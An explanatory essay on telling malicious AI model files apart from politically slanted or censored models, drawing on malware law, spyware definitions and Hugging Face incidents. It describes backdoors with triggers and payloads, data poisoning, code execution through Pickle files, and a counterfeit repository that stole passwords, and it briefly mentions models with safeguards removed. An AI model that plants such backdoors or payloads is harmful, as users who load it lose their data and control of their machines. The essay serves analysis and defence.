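# Where to draw the line between a malicious AI model and a slanted one

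## What a model is made of and how it can be made to misbehave

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour comes from training on examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Companies and hobbyists share trained models much as they share other software, so most people who run a model did not make it and have to trust whoever did.

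Trust in a model can fail in very different ways. In 2024, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from the security company JFrog, described a model that a new user had uploaded to Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. Loading the model opened a connection that gave a stranger control of the computer. Another model might be a chatbot that answers most questions well but will not discuss the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the subjects that Chinese models restrict under Chinese law. Almost everyone would call the first model malicious. People use other words for the chatbot, such as censored, biased or compliant with the law, and they disagree about which one fits.

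### Weights, training and the model file

Nearly all current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by the strengths of the connections, adds up the results and passes a number on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these strengths weights. A large language model has billions of them, and together they determine how it responds.

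Training sets the weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs the model on billions or trillions of examples. A language model usually predicts the next piece of a text, and after each error an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If L measures the error and w is one weight, the algorithm replaces w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where the small number η sets the step size. Pre-training takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning then continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images, or on answers that human raters have scored. Fine-tuning shapes much of what a model will decline to do.

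Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code. A refusal comes from a pattern in a great deal of arithmetic rather than a written instruction, and researchers mostly learn of it by asking the model questions. Some patterns are easier to locate than others. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request.

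A developer shares a model as a file that contains its weights and settings, such as the template that formats each question. Some file formats can also hold program code, which the computer runs as it loads the file. One example from the security company ReversingLabs is Pickle, a popular format from the programming language Python that developers still use although its dangers are well known. Hugging Face has developed a safer format. ReversingLabs adds that code in a model file is not always a sign of bad intent, but that somebody should document and approve it.

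The public normally uses a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters. The company that runs such a system can also give the model standing instructions, known as a system prompt.

It matters which of these layers holds a behaviour. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that a restriction in the provider's own service affects only that service, whereas a restriction in the weights is present in every copy. Their tests could not separate the two layers, but they found that Chinese-developed models refused a political request more often when it concerned China than when the same request concerned another country. This gap appeared even among models whose weights anyone can download. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* also suggests that training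 is involved, because the censorship-like behaviour of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reappears in models distilled from it, meaning models that learned by imitating its answers.

### The people in the chain

Several parties handle a model. The developer trains it. A distributor, such as Hugging Face, hosts the file; *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) lists hosts separately from the creators and users of a model. The deployer adapts the model and builds it into a product, and the user gives it tasks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds the recipient, who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in it. A loan applicant whose bank relies on a model would be a recipient.

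Law draws the divisions a little differently. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of systems and deployers of those systems. Real firms can fall into more than one category. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map the ties between about 9,700 organisations. They note that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and a chatbot deployer. Nvidia, which makes both chips and models, has bought Hugging Face.

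Cen and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations build a system together. Users know best what they will do with a model but may not know about flaws introduced earlier, and no single party has all the relevant information. Harm can enter at almost any point: through the developer, through an outsider whose text ends up in the training data, through someone who uploads an altered copy, or through a deployer's instructions.

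### Backdoors, poisoned data and slants

A backdoor is behaviour that someone put into a model and that appears only under a particular condition. This condition is called the trigger, and it may be a word or a topic in the input. The payload is what the model or the file does once the harmful part is active. For example, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an attacker can make an image-recognition model give a wrong label of the attacker's choosing whenever a small square of white pixels appears in the picture.

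JFrog uses "backdoor" in the older sense of a secret way into a computer. The file it found needed no special word or topic to trigger it, because its payload ran as soon as somebody loaded the model.

Data poisoning is one way to create a backdoor. The attacker places material in the training data to change how the model behaves. Someone who can alter the weights directly, which Vassilev and colleagues call model poisoning, does not need to poison the data.

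The US standards agency NIST defines a *trojan* in machine learning as "a malicious modification to a model that is difficult to detect". It may look harmless, but "upon a signal from an attacker" it can change the system's intended function and cause "a malicious behavior desired by the attacker". This signal, or trigger, has to be rare in normal use, or users would grow suspicious.

This definition describes an attack well but is a poor test of malice, because it uses the word "malicious" twice and a reader must already know what counts as malicious to apply it. It also assumes that the attacker is not the person who decided the system's intended function. If the developer plants the behaviour, it is hard to say whose intention the behaviour departs from. The NIST catalogue does not cover accidental flaws. Bengio and colleagues define a related term, tampering, as secret interference with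 a system's development to influence its behaviour. That definition requires secrecy but not harm, so the two terms would classify some cases differently.

A slant is a consistent lean in a model's answers towards some values, groups or viewpoints, whatever its cause. The developer may have chosen it, the law may require it, or it may have come unintentionally from the training text, for example from state-controlled media. A planted slant is one that someone put in covertly to serve an undisclosed aim. Slants and backdoors can overlap. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, studies backdoors whose payload is a biased account of one topic.

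### What hangs on the label

Platforms delete or block what they judge to be malicious. Hugging Face's policy makes malicious code "subject to immediate action", according to the copy on ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents. When ReversingLabs reported two harmful models to Hugging Face in January 2025, the platform removed them in less than 24 hours. In November 2026 it blocked another five, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*. Anyone who uploads such a file may also face prosecution, because breaking into computers is a crime in most countries. Platforms can also warn users instead of removing a file. At the time of JFrog's report, Hugging Face marked suspicious Pickle files as unsafe but still let people download them.

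A slanted model usually stays available. Its developer may disclose how far it leans. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gives its Claude models a score of 94% for political even-handedness on its own test. Outsiders can also measure and criticise the slant. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) examined models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, although the Board can make binding decisions only on individual pieces of content on Meta's platforms. Customers who dislike a slant can avoid the model, and governments can regulate it, though not all in the same direction. Chinese rules require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, so a refusal that a user abroad calls censorship may be the provider's legal duty at home.

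Some models fit neither description. Stokel-Walker counts more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. Such a model doesn't harm the person who runs it, but that person can use it to attack others. Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access, and in early October it took down one whose name advertised offensive hacking. It left up others with similar advertising and did not respond when asked why, so outsiders cannot tell where it draws the line.

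Both kinds of mistake do harm. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the platform and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. "Victims" is probably too strong, since a download is not yet an infection and one person can download a file twice. Still, removing a model from the platform does not remove the copies that people already have. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that a developer cannot recall any model once its weights have been released for download.

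With only five malicious repositories in 3.3 million, a scanner that wrongly flagged just one harmless repository in 10,000 would flag about 327 harmless ones along with the five, so more than 98% of its flags would be wrong. The owners of those harmless repositories would often be researchers. JFrog found that most of the "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that code could run, for example by opening the calculator. GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, accordingly bans people from delivering malicious programs but lets them publish malware for research.

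Errors are harder to count with slants. A platform or government that treats an open slant as malware gains a reason to delete models for their opinions, and the rule has no obvious limit because every model has some slant. If it instead treats a planted slant as just another opinion, nobody has a duty to remove it, and people keep mistaking somebody's covert message for a neutral answer.

### Five questions

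As NIST defines it, a trojan is harmful, activates on a signal, is hard to detect, departs from the intended function and does what an attacker wants. Many real cases have only some of these features, so it helps to check for each one separately.

1. What does the model do? It may take over a computer, or it may leave a reader with a one-sided account of history. The answer should include who suffers the effect, the user or somebody else.

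2. Does the behaviour wait for a hidden condition? A refusal to discuss Tiananmen also appears only when a certain subject comes up, but anyone can discover that condition by asking.

3. Is the behaviour concealed? A slant that colours every answer has no trigger, and its maker may hide it all the same. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* separates outright refusal from evasive replies, and an evasive reply can keep a user from noticing that there is a restriction at all.

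4. Did the people it affects authorise it? A deployer may accept a restriction that its users never hear about, and a recipient has no say in the matter.

5. Did anyone intend it? This can be hard to settle even for the model with the remote connection. The address in the file belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page of a near-identical model warned people not to download it, so JFrog thinks that the authors may have been researchers. JFrog let the file connect from a decoy computer and waited. No commands came, and after a day the connection dropped.

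## What makes ordinary software malicious: intent, consent and harm

Security companies and legislators had to define malicious software, or malware, long before anyone shared AI models. Malware includes viruses, which copy themselves into other files, and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Hardly anyone disputes these examples, but written definitions differ, mainly in how much weight they give to what the author intended, what the computer's owner permitted and what the program does.

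### How security organisations define malware

In its 2013 guide to handling malware, NIST defined malware as a program "covertly inserted into another program" with the intent to destroy data, run intrusive programs or otherwise harm the victim's system. Under this definition, a program is malware only if someone meant harm and hid the program. Security specialists sort such harm into loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), loss of integrity (something changes that should not) and loss of availability (a file or system doesn't work when its owner needs it).

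Other US government definitions are looser. In one entry in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, the software is only "usually" inserted covertly, and the intent can be as mild as annoying the victim. The same glossary defines malicious code as code "intended to perform an unauthorized function or process" that will harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which combines intent, permission and effect. The IADC Lexicon's *malicious code* gives that definition alongside another that leaves out intent and covers any software that compromises a system through an unauthorised function. Under the second definition, an update that wiped files because of a programmer's mistake could count as malicious code, even though "malicious" implies an intent to harm. NIST tells readers of its *Glossary* not to treat the definitions it collects as "official" or "preferred", apart from some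 that come directly from laws and similar texts.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also looks at the owner's intentions. Its definition, which the Council of Europe quoted in a 2013 guidance note, includes software that subverts systems "for use other than that intended by their owners". A program that secretly uses a stranger's computer to mine cryptocurrency may damage nothing, but it fits this definition because the owner didn't intend the computer to be used that way.

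Security companies need rules that an analyst can apply to a file without knowing who wrote it. F-Secure classifies each file by the actions it can perform. Microsoft defines malware as "an application or code that compromises user security", but adds that malware generally aims to trick or defraud people. ESET's *Real-time & Machine learning protection* relies more on intent, and describes a potentially unwanted application as one whose intent is "not unequivocally malicious".

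These approaches can classify the same software differently. Microsoft classes hacking tools, which people can use to gain unauthorised access to a computer, as malware, while F-Secure classes them as potentially unwanted applications. Two competent analysts could disagree because an intruder and a company testing its own defences may use the same tool.

### What the criminal law requires

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers malware without mentioning it by name. The relevant provision, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A), applies to anyone who "knowingly causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and by doing so "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Prosecutors therefore have to prove intent, lack of permission and damage. Nearly any computer on the internet is protected, because the definition includes machines that affect interstate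 or foreign commerce. A first offender faces up to ten years in prison if the damage has one of several listed consequences, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines damage as "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of information, programs, data or systems. This definition omits confidentiality, so a program that copies a file and leaves the original intact may cause no damage under the Act. Prosecutors would probably rely instead on the Act's provision against obtaining information through unauthorised access. Congress also barred civil suits under the Act over negligently designed software.

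California covers copying more directly. The California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024) makes it a crime to knowingly introduce a "computer contaminant" into a computer, meaning a set of instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" without the permission of the information's owner. Instructions designed only to record or transmit information can qualify, even if they damage nothing. The information's owner need not own the computer, so a company might agree to run a program on its own servers and still have no right to let that program send out a client's files.

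The word "designed" refers to the purpose of whoever wrote the instructions, but the crime is introducing them, so someone who knowingly passes on another person's virus is also guilty.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime, also covers people who make or distribute the tools. In the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), the article applies to a device, including a program, "designed or adapted primarily for the purpose of committing" offences such as illegal access or interference with data. The person must act without right and intend that someone use the device for such an offence. Authorised security testing is exempt.

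The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters debated whether to cover only tools made exclusively or specifically for crime, but feared that prosecutors would almost never be able to prove such a case. They also rejected covering every tool, because then only a person's state of mind would separate a crime from ordinary business. They required both an objective feature of the tool, its primary design, and a specific intent by the person.

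Whether an act is "without right" depends partly on permission. The report gives the example of new internet software that disables similar programs already on a computer. It changes the system, perhaps seriously, but this is not a crime because the operator chose to install it. The phrase also exempts lawful acts of government, such as maintaining public order.

The drafters had much more trouble agreeing on how to treat opinions than on viruses. Most of their governments condemned racist propaganda, and many drafters wanted to make spreading it through computers a crime, but some delegations objected on grounds of free expression. The committee left the subject to a separate protocol, which followed in 2003. The treaty itself does cover some content, including child sexual abuse material.

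### Why the industry created a middle class

In the early 2000s, many people found programs on their computers that showed advertisements or tracked what they did online. These programs often did no damage as criminal law defines it, and their makers could say that users had agreed to them. BetaNews' *Coalition Offers Definition for 'Spyware'* described how such companies put their terms at the end of long licence agreements that few people read. Security companies that removed the programs risked lawsuits from the makers, and LinuxSecurity's *Coalition Issue Definitions For 'Spyware'* lists fending off these lawsuits as one reason to agree on common definitions.

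The Anti-Spyware Coalition, an alliance of software companies, security firms and consumer groups, took on the task in 2005. In the draft quoted in Princeton CITP's *What is Spyware?*, the test was whether a technology impaired users' control. The final version added consent. As The Register (2005) reported, it covered "spyware and other potentially unwanted technologies" that someone deployed without appropriate user consent, or in ways that impair users' control over

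- material changes to their experience, privacy or security,
- the use of their computer's resources, or
- the collection and use of their personal information.

This definition doesn't depend on the author's intent, so an analyst only has to find out what users knew, what they agreed to and whether they could stop the program.

The Anti-Spyware Coalition's draft definitions did not specify how much consent was enough, so the coalition developed a risk model that graded individual behaviours. It completed the model on 12 January 2006, according to CIPPIC's *Anti-Spyware Coalition Releases Final "Risk Model" Document* (2006). BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines* lists installing a program without permission and intercepting email as high risk, changing a browser's home page as medium, and collecting data with cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, as low.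 Advertisements were graded on a similar scale. According to MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Issues Final Guidelines*, an advertisement was low risk if it clearly showed which program had produced it and high risk if it gave no source.

The guidelines also graded consent. News On 6's *Anti-spyware coalition publish guidelines on risks* reported that a program scored well if people downloaded it separately in a clearly labelled package, and badly if it buried the description of its behaviour in legal language. This is more realistic than treating every click on "I agree" as equal.

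The model did not settle every case. SC Media's *Group finalizes spyware detection guidelines* called the model's criteria objective, but each company could decide how much weight to give each behaviour, so two companies could agree on every fact about a program and still reach different verdicts. The coalition left some of this latitude deliberately, according to EDUCAUSE's *Anti-Spyware Coalition Risk Model Description*, because critics had feared that developers would design around any fixed definition and then call their programs legitimate.

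Microsoft still uses a version of this approach. It calls software "unwanted" if, for example, it fails to give prominent notice of what it does, sends out data without consent or resists removal. It also has a category of potentially unwanted applications, such as programs that insert advertisements into web pages, and says that these "aren't considered malware". This milder category includes software that behaves differently when a security product is present, even though hiding from inspection might seem a strong sign of bad faith.

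The middle category creates a risk that a security company will start enforcing its own taste. Michael Johnson, a Microsoft analyst, explained in 2013 that the company had narrowed its criteria because it did not want to dictate what people's experience of Windows looked like or act as "the Internet-police". The boundary is also unstable, as spyware shows. The coalition grouped it with potentially unwanted technologies, whereas NIST's *spyware* entry classifies secretly installed software that gathers information as a type of malicious code.

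### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

The choice of label can also have legal consequences. Enigma Software's security program, SpyHunter, competes with a product from Malwarebytes. In 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for potentially unwanted programs and began to flag Enigma's software. Enigma sued for false advertising, among other things, and alleged that Malwarebytes had used the labels to harm a competitor. A federal district court dismissed the case because it regarded "malicious", "threat" and "potentially unwanted program" as opinions, and the Lanham Act, the US law on false advertising, applies only to claims of fact.

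In June 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit revived Enigma's false-advertising claim. The majority held that when a computer-security company calls a competitor's software "malicious" and a "threat" to a customer's computer, that is more a claim of fact than an opinion. Customers pay such a company to find out whether a program is dangerous, and evidence about the program can show whether the company was right. The holding did not extend to "potentially unwanted program", a phrase that depends much more on what a particular user wants. Because the case was at an early stage, the court had to assume that Enigma's allegations were true, and it did not decide whether SpyHunter was malicious.

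Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented. He regarded the labels as judgments on which security companies can differ, and he warned that the risk of liability would discourage them from flagging programs. The companies' own criteria give him some support. Malwarebytes' *PUP Reconsideration Information* lists checkable conduct, such as exaggerating the danger of harmless files to frighten people into buying something, but also predominantly negative user ratings. Malwarebytes admits there that it sometimes misclassifies programs, and it lets developers request another review. Enigma also classifies other developers' software. Its *SpyHunter's Threat Assessment Criteria* describes categories for malware, potentially unwanted programs and privacy issues, and cites the Anti-Spyware Coalition's risk model as one of its sources.

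The majority seems right about the core meaning of "malicious". The word would be of little use to customers if it meant only that the security company disliked a program. The ruling concerns competitors' advertising, so it does not directly govern what a researcher or a government may say. But a company that sells AI models and calls a rival's model malicious should expect to have to show what the model does. It has more latitude to call the model "unwanted".

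### Weights that run no code of their own

Some model files contain only numbers, so loading one runs no code from whoever made the model. A separate program that the user trusts reads the weights and does the arithmetic. If somebody has deliberately trained such a model to behave badly, some of the definitions fit it better than others.

| Definition | What it mainly requires | Fit with weights alone |
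| --- | --- | --- |
| NIST, malware | Harmful intent and covert insertion | Uncertain, because it covers a "program" |
| Microsoft, malware | Harm to user security | Uncertain, because it covers an "application or code" |
| U.S. Code, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Intentional damage without authorisation | Weights are "information", but there must be damage |
| California Penal Code, contaminant | Instructions designed to act without the owner's permission | Uncertain, because weights may not be "instructions" |
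| Council of Europe, Article 6 | Primary design for a computer crime, plus intent | "Device" may be wide enough, but the purpose must be a listed offence |
| The Register, coalition definition | Missing consent or impaired control | Fits best, although its authors had ordinary software in mind |

It is unclear whether California's definition of a computer contaminant covers model weights. The legislature defined a computer program as instructions or statements "and related data", but a contaminant as instructions only. A defence lawyer could argue that the legislature left out data on purpose, and that weights are data. A prosecutor could answer that weights determine what the computer does just as surely as written commands, and that the program that loads them is useless without them. The prosecutor's argument better describes how models work, but courts tend to read criminal statutes narrowly,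 which favours the defence. Federal prosecutors avoid the problem because Congress listed "information" alongside programs and code.

They would still have to show damage, which depends largely on what the model is connected to. For example, a maker could train an agent, a model that can act on a user's files, to delete those files when a certain phrase appears. The deletion would impair the availability of data. If the maker sent the model to the user for that purpose, the case would fit the federal offence well, even though every harmful act came from numbers that another program processed.

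A chatbot trained to favour one political party, by contrast, leaves the user's files and computer working exactly as before. A slanted answer is hard to count as impairing the integrity of information, because the model has only just produced it and no intact version existed to damage. If it did count, anyone who emailed a deliberate lie would be damaging the recipient's computer. The person harmed also may not own a computer involved in the exchange. For example, a voter who reads a leaflet that someone else wrote with the chatbot has lost nothing that these statutes protect.

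Permission is a clearer test. Suppose an intruder breaks into a developer's server and alters its model. Article 4 of the Budapest Convention covers altering computer data without right, which includes harmful changes to the data's information content, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. This applies whether the intruder adds a backdoor or a political slant. A developer that trains the same slant into its own model alters only its own data. The same weights can therefore result from a crime or from an ordinary business decision, and nobody could tell which from the model's answers.

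Data poisoning lies somewhere between the two. An attacker who publishes misleading text and waits for developers to collect it never enters anyone's computer, but may still have knowingly sent information to impair the integrity of a model. Whether that counts as damage without authorisation is debatable.

Choosing to run a program does not mean agreeing to everything it does. Microsoft describes Trojans as malware that looks legitimate so that people will install it. Similarly, a user who downloads an AI agent has not agreed to let it secretly delete data. With a hidden slant, it is less clear what permission the maker has exceeded, because the user asked for an answer and received one. Microsoft's requirement that programs give prominent notice of their behaviour and purpose comes closest to identifying the wrong. But Microsoft wrote its rules to keep people in control of their devices,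 and a slanted answer does not take away that control.

Another of Microsoft's malware categories, the "obfuscator", doesn't work for AI models at all. It covers programs that hide their code and purpose so that security software has trouble detecting them. Unreadable code can be a warning sign in an ordinary program, since somebody usually made it unreadable, but every model's weights are hard to read, even when its makers have nothing to hide.

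### Can disclosure and consent replace intent?

Definitions that depend on intent are hard for analysts to apply, because analysts can examine what a program does but can't see why someone wrote it that way. Microsoft acknowledged in an older text, reposted by Ink in *How Microsoft identifies Unwanted Programs*, that the same technology can appear in unwanted software and in software that people want, such as antivirus programs. Antivirus programs and some spyware both inspect private files, run constantly and resist attempts to switch them off. Even when JFrog had a harmful file to examine, it could not be sure whether criminals or researchers had written it.

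The usual way to judge intent is to look at disclosure and consent, which both leave evidence. An analyst can compare what the maker told users with what the program does. If a company openly sells a remote-control program and customers install it on their own machines, the maker's private motives hardly matter. If the maker hides the same function inside a game, the concealment is evidence of bad intent, because honest makers rarely need to hide what they are asking permission for. This approach works well for most ordinary software and explains much of the success of the middle class of software. It can also work for weights, since a tester can compare a model's behaviour with its documentation.

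Consent has limits as a test. Users can agree on paper without understanding what they agreed to, as the buried licence terms showed, and a vague warning that a model "may contain biases" could excuse almost anything. A user's consent also cannot authorise harm to other people. Someone who downloads a model advertised for breaking into computers knows what they are getting, but the owners of those computers have agreed to nothing. For such a model, it is more useful to ask what the tool is primarily designed for, as the Budapest drafters did, than whether the user gave informed consent.

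Intent is harder to infer from non-disclosure when the software is an AI model. A programmer who writes a function that copies passwords knows it is there, so failing to disclose it is suspicious. The developer of a large model discovers many of its behaviours only by testing it after training, and may never discover some of them. If the documentation omits a slant, the developer may have concealed it or never noticed it. Non-disclosure is therefore good evidence of intent only if there is also reason to think the developer knew about the slant. How far examining the model itself can establish that knowledge is a separate question.

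## Harmful code in model files, and what security advisories cover

A model file that contains program code can damage a computer in the same ways as any other program, so the usual definitions of malware fit it well. Many people who load such a file don't expect this, because they think of a model as data, like a photograph.

### Why loading a model can run code

A computer holds a model in memory as a collection of objects, such as blocks of numbers and the names of layers. To share the model, a developer converts these objects into a stream of bytes, which the recipient's computer converts back into objects. Pickle does this by storing instructions for rebuilding each object, which the recipient's computer carries out as it reads the file. Rebuilding some objects requires calling a function, so an instruction can name a function to call, and Pickle's designers put no limit on which one.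 Whoever wrote the file can therefore make the recipient's computer start a program or open a network connection, with the permissions of the person who loaded the file.

A file that stores only numbers has no instructions for the computer to run. Hugging Face's safer format, safetensors, stores a short description of each block of numbers followed by the numbers themselves, which the loading program just copies into memory. The blog Hive Security explains that safetensors has no "deserialization hooks", or points during loading when a file can run its own code. If somebody put a harmful command among the numbers, the computer would treat its bytes as weights instead of running it.

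Pickle is still common. PyTorch, one of the most popular libraries for building models, saves them in what ReversingLabs describes as basically a compressed Pickle file. PyTorch's option to load only the weights reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Hugging Face told ReversingLabs that it could ban Pickle, do nothing, or look for a middle way, and it chose to allow the files and scan them. A ban would have blocked many harmless models.

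JFrog (2025) lists formats in which code can run after the model has loaded, when it processes an input. One is GGUF, the format of the five malicious models that Düzgün found in 2026. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a file can hold instructions that a computer will run at any point than whether they run on loading.

Safetensors also can't guarantee that the numbers in a file are the ones the model's owner published. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer. Its researchers showed that an attacker could impersonate the automated account that converts models to safetensors, and use other people's trust in that account to replace their models. The replacement might contain no code.

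### Three discoveries on Hugging Face

In its 2024 scan of the platform, JFrog found about 100 models with what it called real, harmful payloads. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% were PyTorch models and the rest used another library, TensorFlow Keras. About 20% opened a connection that let a stranger control the computer. Around half could "hijack" objects on the user's device, which presumably means replacing parts of a running program.

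JFrog says the figure of 100 excludes false alarms. But most such payloads were researchers' demonstrations, so the figure is closer to a count of files that could run somebody else's code than to a count of attacks.

A model file can hurt the people who load it even if a researcher uploaded it. JFrog argued that whoever uploaded the models with the remote connection had broken a basic principle of security research by publishing a working exploit, because the connection went to a real address. Users complained about another model from one of the accounts involved, which JFrog took as a sign that people had been harmed. Hugging Face blocked that model after several reports.

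Later counts vary. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models, or at most 0.04%. That is still a far higher share than the five repositories in 3.3 million that Düzgün found. The results depend too much on what each scanner looks for to infer a trend from them.

In February 2025, ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that contained harmful code. *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (Help Net Security, 2025) described how the code checked which operating system it was running on and then opened a remote connection suited to that system. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe, and the company later improved it. ReversingLabs thought that both models looked more like a trial of a new method than a finished attack, partly because the uploaders had not imitated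 a popular model. Hugging Face still removed both quickly, which suggests that it did not need to know why somebody had uploaded them.

The clearest case came in May 2026. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a counterfeit of OpenAI's model Privacy Filter. The counterfeiters copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. Their one important change was to tell users to start the model by running a script. The script displayed fake training output while it downloaded and ran a program that stole data from Windows computers. The program collected browser passwords and login cookies, Discord account data, cryptocurrency wallets, access keys and screenshots, and sent them to a server. On Macs and Linux machines, the script failed without any visible error.

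The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that a computer could easily generate, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody has published a reliable count of victims.

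HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained a nearly identical script. Their names borrowed from well-known models, including ones from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. A buyer who heard only that "a DeepSeek model" had stolen passwords could easily blame the wrong company. Recording provenance helps prevent this mistake, because a repository's name is weak evidence of who made its contents.

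The counterfeit model's weights had nothing to do with the theft. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, wipe it and replace every password stored on it. That advice would be the same whatever the model could do. There is also much less doubt about intent than with the models that JFrog and ReversingLabs found, because a researcher can show that code runs by opening a calculator and has no need to collect strangers' passwords and wallets under OpenAI's name.

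### Data that a file steals and data that a service collects

The program behind the counterfeit exfiltrated data, meaning it took files that its victims had never meant to share and sent them to strangers. People often use similar language about chatbots that collect personal data, but the route and the remedy are different.

When somebody types a question into DeepSeek's app, the app sends it to the company's servers, where the model runs. ChatGPT works the same way. Each company's privacy terms and data protection law determine what it may keep and with whom it may share it. A company can break that law badly or collect more than it admits, and an investigator can look for both by examining the app and its network traffic.

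None of this applies to a person who downloads the weights of DeepSeek's R1 in a format that stores only numbers and runs them on a computer without an internet connection. DeepSeek receives nothing from that computer. If another company runs the same weights on its own servers and offers them as a service, users' questions go to that company, and its terms apply. A finding about DeepSeek's app is therefore good evidence against using the app but weak evidence about the weights. Checking the weights and finding no problems doesn't show whether the app is safe.

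The separation is less clear for agents. Weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but a model with access to email or a web browser can make the surrounding software send data. A scan for code in the file won't show whether somebody secretly trained the model to do this, because that behavior would be in the weights.

### Why most warnings are false

Hugging Face scans the files that people upload and shows the results. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, tells users in *Hugging Face* that models can contain unsafe code and that they can check the scan results before downloading. This advice is sensible if the results are reliable.

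In March 2025 JFrog reported that it had examined every model on Hugging Face that Pickle scanning had labeled "unsafe", and that more than 96% of the warnings were false alarms. It also said that its own scanner, which Hugging Face had just added, would eliminate 96% of the existing false alarms. These are separate claims. Suppose scanners flag 1,000 models, of which 960 are harmless and 40 are dangerous. Removing 96% of the false alarms leaves about 38. Even if the new scanner keeps all 40 real warnings, almost half of the remaining warnings will be wrong. That would be a large improvement on 96%, but both figures come from JFrog, which sells security products.

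Many of the errors occurred because the older scanners flagged any file containing a function that attackers often use. One that often triggered false alarms was a Python function that fetches a part of an object by name. Attackers can use it to reach dangerous commands, but ordinary machine-learning libraries use it all the time. In JFrog's example, the flagged line only looked up the part of an image-recognition model that processes a picture. Somebody had uploaded that file as a test and included in its name that the model was harmless and that any detection would be a false positive.

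Models built with TensorFlow had a similar problem. Scanners marked more than 28,000 of them as "suspicious", mainly because they contained a kind of layer that can hold program code. One of these models had three million downloads a month. JFrog warned that users learn to ignore a label that appears so often, even when it is right. The scanners also missed some dangerous files.

These scanners flag code for what it could do, even if its actual use is harmless. JFrog's method also extracts the code and examines how it uses a function, which comes closer to identifying its purpose. This takes more work, but it makes an "unsafe" label informative.

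Even so, inferring purpose from code is harder than JFrog suggests. One of its examples of a missed threat is a model that opens the Windows calculator. JFrog concedes that this command "seems harmless" but says the model contains "clear malicious intent", since an attacker could replace the command with a worse one. But in its report the year before, JFrog had described opening a calculator as a harmless demonstration and had identified another model from the same account as an upload by its own researchers. A working demonstration shows that a file could carry an attack, which is worth a warning, but it doesn't show that anyone intends to attack.

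I think a scanner should report separately whether the file can run code, what the code does, and what the analyst infers about the author. A cautious company could then block every file that can run code, while a researcher could keep a file whose code only opens a calculator.

### What the CVE catalogue counts

Security teams track known flaws through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue that gives each flaw its own number. Several hundred companies and other bodies can assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The definition also refers to conditions that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy.

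The rules don't exempt AI, and an organisation may not base its decision to assign a number solely on a product's use of machine learning. But a behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability, which excludes most biased answers. A one-sided account of a war, for example, doesn't give an attacker more access or stop a system from working.

The rules also exclude most malware. General-purpose code that is deliberately malicious "must not" count as a vulnerability, so the fake Privacy Filter would probably get no CVE number. The numbers help people find repairs for mistakes in things they want to keep using, which doesn't apply to a password stealer. The lack of a CVE number is therefore no evidence that a model is harmless.

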